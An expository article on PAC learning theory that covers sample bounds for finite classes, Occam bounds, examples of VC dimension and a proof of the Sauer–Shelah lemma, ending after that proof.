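# Why a concept class of infinite VC dimension cannot be PAC learned, and how VC dimension replaces the number of hypotheses in sample bounds

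## What does it mean for a class of concepts to be PAC learnable?

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how many examples, and how much computation, an algorithm needs to learn to classify new cases well. Its standard model is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which deals with yes/no rules. An algorithm receives random examples labeled by a true rule, which belongs to a known collection of candidate rules. The collection is PAC learnable if a fixed, finite number of examples is enough to find a good approximation to the true rule, whichever candidate that is and whatever the distribution of the examples.

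The PAC model grew out of Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which treated learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming, and looked for kinds of program that a machine could provably acquire in a feasible number of steps. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (short version 1986, full version 1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gave the model the form that most later work uses. They also proved its central theorem, that a class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Blumer and colleagues drew their methods from work on pattern recognition that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had published in the early 1970s.

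### Concepts, samples and error

The *domain* X is the set of objects to be classified. A *concept* is a function that labels each object in X either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Equivalently, it is the set of objects labeled 1. A *concept class* C is a set of concepts. Blumer and colleagues use the running example of "medium build" in men, which they take to mean a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". Here X is the plane, with weight on one axis and height on the other, so each man is a point and the concept is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If a learner knows that the concept has this shape but not where its four sides lie, C is the class of all axis-parallel rectangles.

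The *target* c is the concept in C that labels the examples. The learner is an algorithm that is given C but not c. Its input is a *labelled sample* of m objects x₁, …, xₘ with their labels c(x₁), …, c(xₘ). The objects are drawn independently from the same probability distribution D on X, which is also unknown. In the example, D describes how common each combination of weight and height is among the men in some population. D can have any form, and weight and height need not be independent.

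From the sample the learner produces a *hypothesis* h, which is again a yes/no rule on X. The *error* of h is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a fresh object from D:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The same distribution D supplies both the training examples and the test examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, motivates this with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest, where what it learned may be useless. Using the same distribution also means that mistakes in regions where D puts little probability hardly matter. If almost no man in the population weighs over 400 pounds, being wrong about all of those men adds almost nothing to a hypothesis's error.

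A finite sample will usually miss some rare objects, and the learner cannot be sure of their labels, so the PAC model allows an error of up to ε, the *accuracy* parameter. A sample can also be very unrepresentative. For example, every man in it might happen to be tall and thin. The model therefore allows the learner to exceed error ε with probability up to δ, the *confidence* parameter. "Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

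### One sample size for every target and every distribution

With these terms the definition is short. A concept class C is *PAC learnable* if there exist a learner A and a function m(ε, δ), with finite values, such that

for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D on X and every target c in C, if A receives at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from D with labels from c, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε.

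The *sample complexity* of C is the smallest m(ε, δ) with which some learner meets this condition.

The order of the quantifiers is essential to the definition. "There exist A and m" comes before "for every D and c", as in a game where the designer of the learner first announces the algorithm and the sample size for each ε and δ. An opponent who knows both then picks the distribution and the target. The class is PAC learnable only if the designer can win whatever the opponent picks.

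Reversing the order gives a much weaker condition. Let X be the positive integers and let C contain every subset of them. Consider a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and answers "no" everywhere else. For any one distribution D, some finite set of integers carries all but ε of the probability, and a long enough sample will very probably contain every integer in that set that has a chance of turning up. So for each D there is a sample size that works. But that size depends on D. If D is uniform on the first thousand integers and the target is "yes" on all of them, the learner has to see 900 different integers to bring its error down to 0.1. If D is uniform on the first million, it has to see 900,000. No single m(0.1, δ) covers all these cases, and so this learner does not PAC learn the class. (Whether a cleverer learner could is a separate matter.)

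The sample size needed can also depend on the target. No uniform sample size exists for the class of all convex polygons in the plane, but Blumer and colleagues find efficient algorithms for it when the sample size may grow with the target's number of edges.

The definition uses the stronger order, in which the sample size cannot depend on D or c, because whoever collects the data has to decide when to stop without knowing either. If the required number of examples did depend on them, one would already need to know a good deal about the answer to tell whether the sample was large enough. Sutherland (2025) points out in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a set of course notes, that the user chooses the class and can easily observe the sample size, so a guarantee in those terms applies to whatever problem comes along. Such a guarantee is pessimistic because it has to hold for the worst distribution,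 and a problem with an easier D may need far fewer examples.

### Which concept the learner outputs

A learner is *consistent* if it always outputs a concept in C that agrees with every training example. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is a more general method that outputs a concept in C with the fewest mistakes on the sample. When the labels come from a target in C, that target makes no mistakes, so the minimum is zero and ERM is consistent.

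A concept that agrees with the sample can still have large error. If C is rich enough, it may contain a concept that matches all m examples and is wrong almost everywhere else. The theory is largely about when this is impossible, or at least very unlikely. Counting the concepts is enough for a finite class, but for an infinite class the theory uses VC dimension instead.

A *proper* learner outputs only concepts in C, while an *improper* one may output any rule on X. Even when C is known to contain the true concept, looking outside it sometimes makes the search easier. Servedio gives an example with rules on strings of n bits. Each rule is an OR of at most k conjunctions, where a conjunction is a condition such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". By the distributive law, each rule can be rewritten as an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most k conditions on single bits. A simple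 elimination algorithm learns ANDs of such clauses in time polynomial in n for any fixed k, but its output need not be an OR of k conjunctions. The definition above allows improper learners, but Sutherland's allows only proper ones. Sutherland's restriction makes learnability slightly harder to achieve and a proof of unlearnability slightly weaker, because the proof doesn't rule out improper learners.

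So far the labels have come from a concept in C. This is called the *realizable* case, and its assumption often fails. If a doctor judges build by eye, two men of the same height and weight may get different labels, and no rectangle can be right about both. In the *agnostic* case, D is a distribution over pairs of an object and a label, with no assumption that any concept in C fits it. A small error may then be impossible, so the error of h must instead be, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most ε above the lowest error that concepts in C can achieve. An agnostic learner also works in the realizable case, where the lowest error is zero. "PAC learnable" without a qualifier means the realizable version.

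### Computing time, and what Valiant's own model was

The definition limits only the number of examples. Blumer and colleagues state that the learner need not be efficient or even computable, and they treat efficient algorithms separately. Valiant's original definition also required polynomial running time, and many computer scientists still require it.

A class that can be learned from a modest number of examples may still be impossible to learn quickly. As Servedio notes, polynomially many examples are enough to learn the class of all Boolean circuits of a given polynomial size, which covers practically anything a computer can do quickly with n bits. Valiant had already given a reason to doubt that any fast algorithm can learn this class. Suppose an encryption scheme stays secure even when an attacker can obtain the encodings of messages he chooses. With the key fixed, the encoding function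 is a small circuit, so a fast learner for small circuits could approximate it from examples and break the scheme. From here on, "learnable" refers only to the number of examples needed, not to computing time.

Valiant's 1984 definition differs from the modern one in more than running time. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) call it a different model. Valiant's learner is given only positive examples, but it can also ask whether any object it chooses is positive. Its hypothesis must never label a negative object positive, though it may miss a small fraction of the positive ones. Valiant also used one parameter for both the error and the chance of failure, and mentioned separate parameters and errors on both positive and negative objects as possible variants.

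These differences change which classes are learnable. Hanneke and colleagues take an infinite domain and the class that consists of the whole domain together with every set that omits exactly one point. A PAC learner can answer "yes" everywhere until it sees a negative example, which must be the missing point and so identifies the target exactly. The learner fails only if the missing point has probability above ε and all m examples avoid it, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough. In Valiant's model, the learner never receives a negative example. Any point that it has neither seen nor asked about might be the missing one, so a hypothesis that is certain to avoid false positives must label all such points negative. When D spreads its probability widely, that hypothesis rejects nearly everything.

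### Learning a rectangle

The class of axis-parallel rectangles illustrates the definition, and Blumer and colleagues give the full argument. The learner finds the smallest and largest weight and height among the positive examples and outputs the rectangle with those four boundaries. If the sample has no positive examples, it outputs the empty set.

Call the target rectangle c and the output h. Since c is a rectangle that contains all the positive examples, and h is the tightest such rectangle, h lies inside c. The negative examples lie outside c and hence outside h, so the learner is consistent. It is also proper, if the empty set counts as a rectangle. h is wrong only on the part of c that it does not cover, so it remains to show that this part probably has small probability under D.

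If c has probability at most ε, so does the uncovered part, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we mark off four strips inside c, one along each side. To get the left strip, we slide a vertical line right from the left side of c and stop at the first position where the part of c from its left side up to and including the line has probability at least ε/4. We define the right, bottom and top strips in the same way. The strips overlap at the corners, but this does not affect the proof.

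Suppose the sample contains at least one point in each strip. The point in the left strip lies in c, so it is a positive example, and h must extend at least that far to the left. The part of c that h misses on the left is therefore strictly to the left of the line. That region has probability at most ε/4, because the line stopped at the first position where the total reached ε/4. The same argument applies to the other three sides. Every point of c outside h lies beyond h on at least one side, so the error of h is at most 4 × ε/4 = ε.

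It remains to bound the chance that some strip gets no point. One example misses the left strip with probability at most 1 − ε/4. All m examples are independent, so they all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4) because 1 − z ≤ e^(−z) for every z. The chance that at least one of four strips stays empty is no more than the sum of the four separate chances:

Pr[some strip is empty] ≤ 4e^(−εm/4).

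This is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 40 × ln 80, or about 175. With that many labelled men, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rectangle that misjudges no more than a tenth of the population. Halving ε to 0.05 doubles the number to about 351, while cutting δ tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, adds only about 92 examples to the original 175.

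The bound depends on neither D nor the position of c, as the order of the quantifiers requires. The definition of the strips makes this work for every distribution. If many men report their weight to the nearest five pounds, D puts positive probability on single vertical lines, and a strip of probability exactly ε/4 may not exist. But there is always a strip with probability at least ε/4 when its inner edge is included and at most ε/4 when it is not.

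The same proof covers boxes in n dimensions, which have 2n sides instead of four, and gives a bound of (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ). For ten measurements per man and the same ε and δ, that is about 1,200 examples. The proof does not extend in any obvious way to circles, half-planes or tilted rectangles, as Blumer and colleagues point out, because it relies heavily on the four sides. But it never uses the number of concepts in the class. The class of rectangles is infinite, because each side can be at any real number, and 176 examples are still enough.

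## How does counting hypotheses bound the sample size, and where does it fail?

The proof for rectangles is tied to their shape. For a class with finitely many concepts, one short argument covers every case, and it uses nothing about the class except its size, |C|. Blumer and colleagues, who credit the result to Vapnik and to an earlier paper of their own, state it for any consistent learner:

Suppose C is finite and a consistent learner receives m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples. Then, for every target in C and every distribution D, the learner has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a concept with error at most ε.

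### Ruling out the bad concepts

For a fixed target c and distribution D, a concept in C is *bad* if its error is above ε. Whether a concept is bad depends on c and D but not on the sample. A bad concept *survives* the sample if it labels all m examples correctly. A consistent learner outputs a concept that fits the sample, so it can fail only if at least one bad concept survives.

A single bad concept h disagrees with c on a random object with probability above ε, so it gets one example right with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so h gets all m of them right with probability below (1 − ε)^m.

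The *union bound*, the step that added up the chances of four empty strips in the rectangle proof, extends this to all the bad concepts together. There are at most |C| of them, so

Pr[some bad concept survives] ≤ |C| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |C| e^(−εm).

The right-hand side is at most δ when εm ≥ ln(|C|/δ), which is the condition in the theorem. The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among the concepts that fit the sample, because with probability at least 1 − δ none of them is bad.

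For a class of one million concepts with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(|C|/δ) = ln(20 million) ≈ 16.8, so 169 examples are enough. A given bad concept survives all 169 with probability at most 0.9^169, or about 1 in 54 million, so the chance that any bad concept in the class survives is less than 2%. A class a thousand times larger needs only 69 more examples, because each extra example cuts every bad concept's chance of survival by at least a tenth.

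This logarithm makes the theorem useful even for enormous classes. One example is the class from the previous section, whose concepts are ANDs of clauses, each an OR of at most k conditions on single bits. With n bits there are 2n conditions, so there are at most (2n)^k clauses and at most 2^((2n)^k) concepts. Blumer and colleagues conclude from this count that a sample size of order (n^k + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough. For n = 10 and k = 2, the upper limit on |C| is 2^400, a number with 121 digits, but 2,803 examples suffice for the same ε and δ.

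### When no concept fits the data

In the agnostic case every concept in C may make mistakes on the sample, so the learner cannot discard a concept at its first mistake. It has to compare sample errors instead, so it needs them to be close to the true errors. *Hoeffding's inequality* bounds the probability that the two are far apart for a single concept. If m independent quantities lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value, their average differs from that value by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). For a fixed concept h, let the quantity for each example be 1 if h gets it wrong and 0 if h gets it right. The average is then h's sample error, and the expected value is its true error.

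Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, apply the inequality with t = ε/2 and add up the failure probabilities over the class. The chance that any concept's sample error is more than ε/2 from its true error is at most 2|C|e^(−mε²/2). Otherwise all the sample errors are accurate at once, a property called *uniform convergence*, and ERM succeeds. Its output h has true error at most ε/2 above its own sample error. That sample error is no higher than the sample error of the best concept in C, which in turn is at most ε/2 above that concept's true error. So h is within ε of the best, and the sample size that guarantees this with probability at least 1 − δ is

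m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|C|/δ).

For the class of a million concepts this comes to 3,501 examples, about 21 times as many as in the realizable case. Dividing by ε² instead of ε multiplies the number by ten, the 2 in front of the logarithm doubles it, and the logarithm's value hardly changes.

The square in 1/ε² comes from random variation in the sample. If a concept's true error is 0.3, its error on 100 examples typically differs from 0.3 by about 0.046, and on 400 examples by about 0.023. Quadrupling the data halves the variation, so distinguishing two concepts whose errors differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The realizable case needs far fewer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the proof for this case only has to exclude bad concepts that make no mistakes on the sample, so it doesn't have to estimate every concept's error. A bad concept makes a mistake on average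 at least once in every 1/ε examples, and one mistake is enough to eliminate it.

Between these two cases the price changes gradually. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a sharper inequality for concepts with small sample error. Combined with the union bound, it guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every concept in C satisfies

error ≤ s + √(2sL/m) + 2L/m, where s is its sample error and L = ln(|C|/δ).

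When s is zero, the square-root term is zero and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If the concept chosen from the class of a million is wrong on 2% of 3,501 examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to 6.9%, and the sharper bound limits it to 4.3%.

### Thresholds on a grid

The theorem gives no bound for an infinite class, although the learner for rectangles needed only 176 examples. This remains a problem even though computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes every class finite in practice. A simpler class than the rectangles shows why. A *threshold* is a concept on the real line that assigns the label 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to every other number.

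Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that (1/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are enough for any consistent learner of thresholds. The argument resembles the one for rectangles, with one strip on each side of the target's cut-off, each just wide enough to have probability at least ε. If the sample has a point in each strip, a cut-off that fits the sample cannot lie beyond either strip, so the objects between it and the true cut-off have probability at most ε. The learned cut-off is wrong on only one side of the true one, so each strip can have the full probability ε instead of a share of it. The chance that m examples miss at least one strip is at most 2(1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 37 examples.

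If cut-offs are allowed only at N grid points, the class has N concepts, and the counting theorem gives a bound of (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples. The two-strip argument still applies, since it works for any consistent learner and any set of allowed cut-offs.

| Allowed cut-offs | Examples by counting | Examples by the direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 | 37 |
| 1 million | 169 | 37 |
| 2³² (32-bit numbers) | 252 | 37 |
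| 2⁶⁴ (64-bit numbers) | 474 | 37 |
| every real number | no finite bound | 37 |

Refining the grid of cut-offs makes learning no harder, yet the bound from counting grows without limit, like ln N. Storing the cut-off in 64 bits instead of 32 nearly doubles the bound, even though the data and the target haven't changed. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David still recommend assuming finite precision to get a rough estimate, though they note that the estimate depends on how the machine represents numbers. If a class has p real parameters and each takes 64 bits, it has at most 2^(64p) concepts, so an agnostic learner needs at most (128p + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε² examples.

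### One risk counted many times

The counting argument fails because the union bound adds the probabilities of events even when they overlap. The sum is then larger than the probability that at least one of the events happens. For neighbouring thresholds, the events overlap almost completely.

Let D be uniform between 0 and 1, put the target's cut-off at 0.5, and allow a million evenly spaced cut-offs. With ε = 0.1, the bad cut-offs are those below 0.4 or above 0.6, about 800,000 in all. A cut-off at 0.7 survives only if no example falls between 0.5 and 0.7, and in that case the cut-off at 0.61 survives too. In general, if any bad cut-off on the right survives, so does the one closest to 0.6. The chance that at least one of these 400,000 cut-offs survives is therefore the chance that the closest one does, which is at most 0.9^m for m examples. The same bound holds on the left, so the chance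 that any bad cut-off survives is at most 2 × 0.9^m, or about 4% for 37 examples.

The union bound instead adds 800,000 terms, as if no two bad cut-offs could survive the same sample. Even with the exact survival chance for each cut-off, the sum for 37 examples is about 960, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Doubling the number of grid points doubles the sum but leaves the real risk at 4%. Any class with many concepts that agree on almost every object has the same problem, so Blumer and colleagues call the number of concepts "too crude a measure" in some cases.

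### Paying by code length

One extension of the counting method does reach some infinite classes. The finite theorem in effect divides the allowed failure probability δ equally, with a share of δ/|C| for each concept. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing the sample, give every concept h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let h have the share w(h)δ. A concept with error above ε survives with probability at most e^(−εm), and this is no more than w(h)δ if ε is at least (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m. Adding up the shares shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept h in C that fits the sample satisfies

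error(h) ≤ (1/m) (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)).

Equal weights of 1/|C| give the finite theorem again. An infinite list of weights can also add up to 1, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … does, so the class may be countably infinite. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) derives such results, called *Occam bounds*, in the same way and credits its versions to work by Langford in 2002.

Code lengths provide convenient weights. If each concept h is described by a string of |h| zeros and ones, and no concept's string is the beginning of another's, then the weights w(h) = 2^(−|h|) add up to at most 1. This is *Kraft's inequality*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove it by imagining a fair coin tossed until the results spell out one of the strings. The string for h comes up with probability 2^(−|h|), and the probabilities of different outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. The term ln(1/w(h)) is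 then |h| ln 2, so at ε = 0.1 each additional bit of description requires about seven more examples.

Suppose the learner outputs the concept with the shortest string among those that fit the sample. The target c fits, so the output's string is no longer than |c| bits, and

m ≥ (1/ε) (|c| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. Take as an example the class of all finite, non-empty sets of positive integers, and let n be the largest member of the target. A string of n bits describes the target, with the k-th bit recording whether k belongs to it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a standard conversion that meets the condition on beginnings and lengthens a string of L bits to about L + 2 log₂ L + 1. For n = 10 the code has 18 bits, and 155 examples are enough at the usual ε and δ. For n = 1,000 it has 1,021 bits, and the bound is 7,107. Since n has no upper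 limit, no single sample size covers every target, and so this argument does not make the class PAC learnable.

A user who does not know the target cannot work out |c| in advance. After training, however, the length of the output h is known, and the bound on error(h) gives a guarantee for h. The guarantee is informative only if the description of h is much shorter than the list of m labels it reproduces, so a learner that writes out the whole sample gets no useful guarantee. Finding the shortest description is often computationally hard, but *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, shows that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest consistent hypothesis gives a fast learning algorithm. A later paper by the same four allows even longer descriptions, as long as their length grows more slowly than the sample, for example like √m.

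In the agnostic case the same division of δ, with Hoeffding's inequality, gives

error(h) ≤ sample error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a bound of this kind to argue that large neural networks do not contradict older learning theory. The method is to train a network, measure its error on the training data, and use the size of the compressed network file as the code length. According to Wilson, researchers have obtained informative guarantees along these lines for models with millions and even billions of parameters. Compression is essential because a million uncompressed 32-bit parameters would require about 1.1 billion examples before the square root in the bound fell to 0.1.

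The title of the 1987 paper refers to the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats the finite theorem as close to a mathematical justification of this principle, because a class is small exactly when every concept in it has a short description. But the choice of code is arbitrary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a language could give a complicated concept 3 bits and a simple one 100,000. The guarantee would still hold, because it depends only on fixing the code before seeing the sample. McAllester, who treats the weights as a "prior" probability distribution over a countable class, likewise assumes no relation between that distribution and the one that produces the data, so a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false.

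Weighting the concepts does not remove the double counting. At most k concepts can have a weight of 1/k or more, so only countably many can have positive weight. If every real number is an allowed cut-off, most thresholds have weight zero and an infinite bound. Allowing only cut-offs with finitely many digits makes the class countable, but the bound then grows with the number of digits in the target's cut-off, even though 37 examples are enough for every target. The union bound still adds up the risks of thresholds that label the sample identically. A better count would treat such thresholds as one, leaving only m + 1 labellings of m distinct points.

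## What does VC dimension count?

VC dimension counts points rather than concepts. It can replace |C| in sample bounds because the labels on its sample are a learner's only information about the target concept.

### From concepts to labellings

On any m points x₁, …, xₘ of the domain, each concept c in C gives a *labelling*, the list c(x₁), …, c(xₘ) of zeros and ones. Only 2^m such lists exist, so on these points even an infinite class acts as a finite one with at most 2^m members. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, describes this as projecting the class onto a finite sample.

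Many classes produce far fewer than 2^m labellings. The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that C produces on any m points. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) shows that Π(m) = m + 1 for thresholds, one labelling for each place where the labels can switch from 1 to 0. An interval on the line labels the points either all 0 or with a single unbroken run of 1s. The first and last points of the run determine it, so Π(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1, or 5,051 labellings of 100 points. The paper also considers the class of all open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1. A union of small open intervals, one around each chosen point, picks out any subset of the m points, so Π(m) = 2^m.

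Π(m) is a maximum over all choices of m points, and the choice can matter, as it does for half-planes. A *half-plane* is everything on one side of a straight line. If three points lie on a line, no half-plane contains only the middle point or only the two outer points, so half-planes produce six of the eight labellings. If the points form a triangle, half-planes produce all eight, so Π(3) = 8.

Π(m) cannot simply replace |C| in the counting proof, because that proof fixes its list of bad concepts before the sample is drawn, while the list of labellings depends on which points are drawn. The proof that finite VC dimension is enough therefore needs an extra step. It also needs Π(m) to be small, and the VC dimension determines whether it is.

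### Shattering

C *shatters* a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of them. The *VC dimension* d of C is the size of the largest set that C shatters, or infinity if C shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. In terms of the growth function, d is the largest number with Π(d) = 2^d. A class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of that set, so if C shatters no set of d + 1 points, it shatters no larger set either.

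Proving that the VC dimension equals d therefore takes two kinds of argument. To show that it is at least d, it is enough to find one set of d points that the class shatters, even if the class fails to shatter others of that size. To show that it is at most d, one has to show that every set of d + 1 points has a labelling that no concept in the class produces. For example, axis-parallel rectangles cannot shatter the four corners of an axis-parallel square, because a rectangle that contains two opposite corners contains all four. But they can shatter four points placed at north, east, south and west, so their VC dimension is at least 4.

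A learner that knows the labels of some points in a shattered set cannot infer the labels of the others, because every combination of labels still fits some concept in the class. The proof that a class of infinite VC dimension cannot be PAC learned relies on this fact.

The VC dimension of a finite class C is at most log₂|C|, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d concepts. A class of a million concepts therefore has VC dimension at most 19, and it can be much smaller. For example, a class of a million thresholds has VC dimension 1.

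### Classes with finite VC dimension

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A cut-off above a single point labels it 1 and a cut-off below labels it 0, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points 0 and the larger 1.

Intervals have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain either one of two points, both or neither. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

The class of unions of at most s intervals on the line has VC dimension 2s. Any labelling of 2s points has at most s runs of ones, since a zero must stand between two runs, and one interval can cover each run. On 2s + 1 points, the labelling 1, 0, 1, …, 0, 1 has s + 1 runs, so s intervals cannot produce it.

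The class of axis-parallel boxes in n dimensions has VC dimension 2n. Blumer and colleagues show that boxes shatter the centres of the 2n faces of a cube. If the cube is centred at the origin, a box around the origin can include or exclude each face's centre independently, by extending far enough in that direction or stopping short. Boxes shatter no set of 2n + 1 points. Choosing one point with the smallest and one with the largest value of each coordinate selects at most 2n points, so at least one is left over. Any box that contains the selected points also contains every leftover point, so no box labels one leftover point 0 and the rest 1.

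**Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1.** A *half-space* is the set of points x with w·x + b > 0 for some vector w and number b. In the plane it is a half-plane. *VC Dimension* (2025), a set of course solutions from Czech Technical University, shows that half-spaces shatter the set made up of the origin and the n unit points, which have one coordinate equal to 1 and the others 0. For any choice of labels +1 and −1, let the coordinates of w be the labels of the unit points, and let b be half the label of the origin. Then w·x + b equals b at the origin and the point's label plus or minus ½ at each unit point, so it has the right sign at all n + 1 points.

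The upper bound follows from *Radon's theorem*, that any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. (The convex hull of a group consists of all weighted averages of its points.) To prove this, we add a coordinate equal to 1 to each point, which gives n + 2 vectors in n + 1 dimensions. These must be linearly dependent, so there are coefficients β₁, …, βₙ₊₂, not all zero, such that Σβᵢxᵢ = 0 and, because of the added coordinate, Σβᵢ = 0. The points with positive coefficients form the first group, and the rest form the second. The positive coefficients add up to some number B, and the negative ones to −B. Moving the negative terms of Σβᵢxᵢ = 0 to the other side and dividing by B shows that a weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second.

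A half-space that contained all of the first group and none of the second would contain every weighted average of the first group and no weighted average of the second. But the two hulls share a point, so no half-space can produce this labelling. For four points in the plane, either one point lies in the triangle formed by the others, or the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. In the second case, no half-plane contains both ends of one diagonal and neither end of the other.

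Blumer and colleagues also give the value n + 1 for balls in n dimensions. Discs and half-planes both have VC dimension 3, although the strip argument for rectangles did not extend to them.

### Classes with infinite VC dimension

The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, because unions of s intervals shatter a set of 2s points for every s. The class of all convex polygons in the plane also has infinite VC dimension, because it shatters any m points on a circle. The polygon whose corners are the points that should get the label 1 leaves out all the others, since it meets the circle only at its corners. (For one or two positive points a thin triangle works, and for none a polygon that avoids all the points.) Convex polygons with at most k sides have VC dimension 2k + 1.

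A class has infinite VC dimension if, for every m, it shatters some set of m points. It does not have to shatter every finite set. Convex polygons have infinite VC dimension, although they never shatter a set in which one point lies in the convex hull of the others. The class also does not have to shatter an infinite set. Finite unions of intervals shatter every finite set of real numbers, but they cannot label all the even positive integers 1 and all the odd ones 0, because that would take infinitely many intervals.

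The VC dimension of a class can differ from the number of adjustable real numbers in each concept. The two are equal in all the finite examples above where that number is fixed, such as the two ends of an interval or the coefficients w and b. But the sine class has only one adjustable number, a, and its VC dimension is infinite. For each real a, it contains the concept that labels x with 1 if sin(ax) > 0 and with 0 otherwise. Czech Technical University and MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* both prove that the VC dimension is infinite by writing the desired labels into the decimal digits of a.

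Take the m points 0.1, 0.01, …, 10^(−m), and any labels for them. Set a = πN, where N is a whole number written with m + 1 digits, allowing leading zeros. The last digit of N is 1. The i-th digit to the left of it is 1 if the i-th point should get the label 0, and 0 if that point should get the label 1. Multiplying N by the i-th point moves the decimal point i places to the left and gives a number t. The i-th point's digit is now just before the decimal point, so the whole part of t is odd if the label is 0 and even if the label is 1. Because N ends in 1, t is never a whole number. The sine of πt is positive when t lies strictly between an even number and the next odd one, and negative when t lies strictly between an odd number and the next even one. So sin(ax) is positive at every point labeled 1 and negative at every point labeled 0.

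For the labels 0, 1, 0 on the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, N is 1011. The three products are 101.1, 10.11 and 1.011. Their whole parts are odd, even and odd, so the sines are negative, positive and negative, as required. The same method works for any number of points and any labelling, so one real parameter is enough to shatter sets of every size. This requires unlimited precision, since a hundred points can need an N with 101 digits. If a must fit in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 concepts and its VC dimension is at most 64.

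Even this class does not shatter every set. No value of a gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0, 1. Ignoring full turns, the first two labels put the angle a between 0° and 90°, and the third then requires it to be at least 60°. So 4a lies between 240° and 360°, where the sine is negative, and the fourth label must be 0. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan study the stronger requirement that a sine wave pass arbitrarily close to any chosen heights between −1 and 1 at the given points. They show this is possible exactly when the points are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with integer coefficients, not all zero, equals zero. The points in the recipe fail this condition because 0.1 is ten times 0.01, yet the class shatters them, so getting every sign right is easier than getting every height right.

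### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

By definition, a class of VC dimension d misses at least one labelling on every set of d + 1 points. That could be a very small loss. If d = 3, it might mean 15 labellings of every four points instead of 16, and one might expect the class to go on producing nearly all the labellings of larger sets. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* rules this out:

If C has VC dimension d, then Π(m) ≤ Φ(d, m) for every m, where Φ(d, m) = (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d).

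Here (m choose i) is the number of ways to pick i points out of m, so Φ(d, m) is the number of subsets with at most d points. Blumer and colleagues, and Livni (2017) in *No Free Lunch & Sauer's Lemma*, both prove the lemma by induction on m, removing one point at a time. The induction covers all classes and all values of d together.

The starting cases are m = 0 and d = 0. If m = 0, there is only the empty labelling, which matches Φ(d, 0) = 1. If d = 0, C shatters no single point, so each point gets the same label from every concept. There is then only one labelling, which matches Φ(0, m) = 1.

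Now let m and d be at least 1, and suppose the lemma holds for m − 1 points. Let F be the set of labellings that C produces on some set S of m points. Choose a point x in S and delete its label from every labelling in F. Labellings that differed only at x now coincide, while all others stay distinct. Let A be the set of shortened labellings, and let B contain those members of A that came from two labellings in F, one with x labelled 0 and one with x labelled 1. Every member of A accounts for one labelling in F, and every member of B for one more, so

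|F| = |A| + |B|.

A is the set of labellings C produces on the m − 1 points other than x. Restricting C to fewer points cannot raise its VC dimension, so by the induction hypothesis |A| ≤ Φ(d, m − 1).

B is also a class of labellings on those m − 1 points, and its VC dimension is at most d − 1. Suppose B shattered a set T of d points. Then each labelling of T would occur in B, and every labelling in B occurs in F with both labels for x. C would therefore shatter the d + 1 points made up of T and x, which contradicts the definition of d. So |B| ≤ Φ(d − 1, m − 1).

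Pascal's rule, (m − 1 choose i) + (m − 1 choose i − 1) = (m choose i), gives Φ(d, m − 1) + Φ(d − 1, m − 1) = Φ(d, m), so adding the two bounds finishes the proof.

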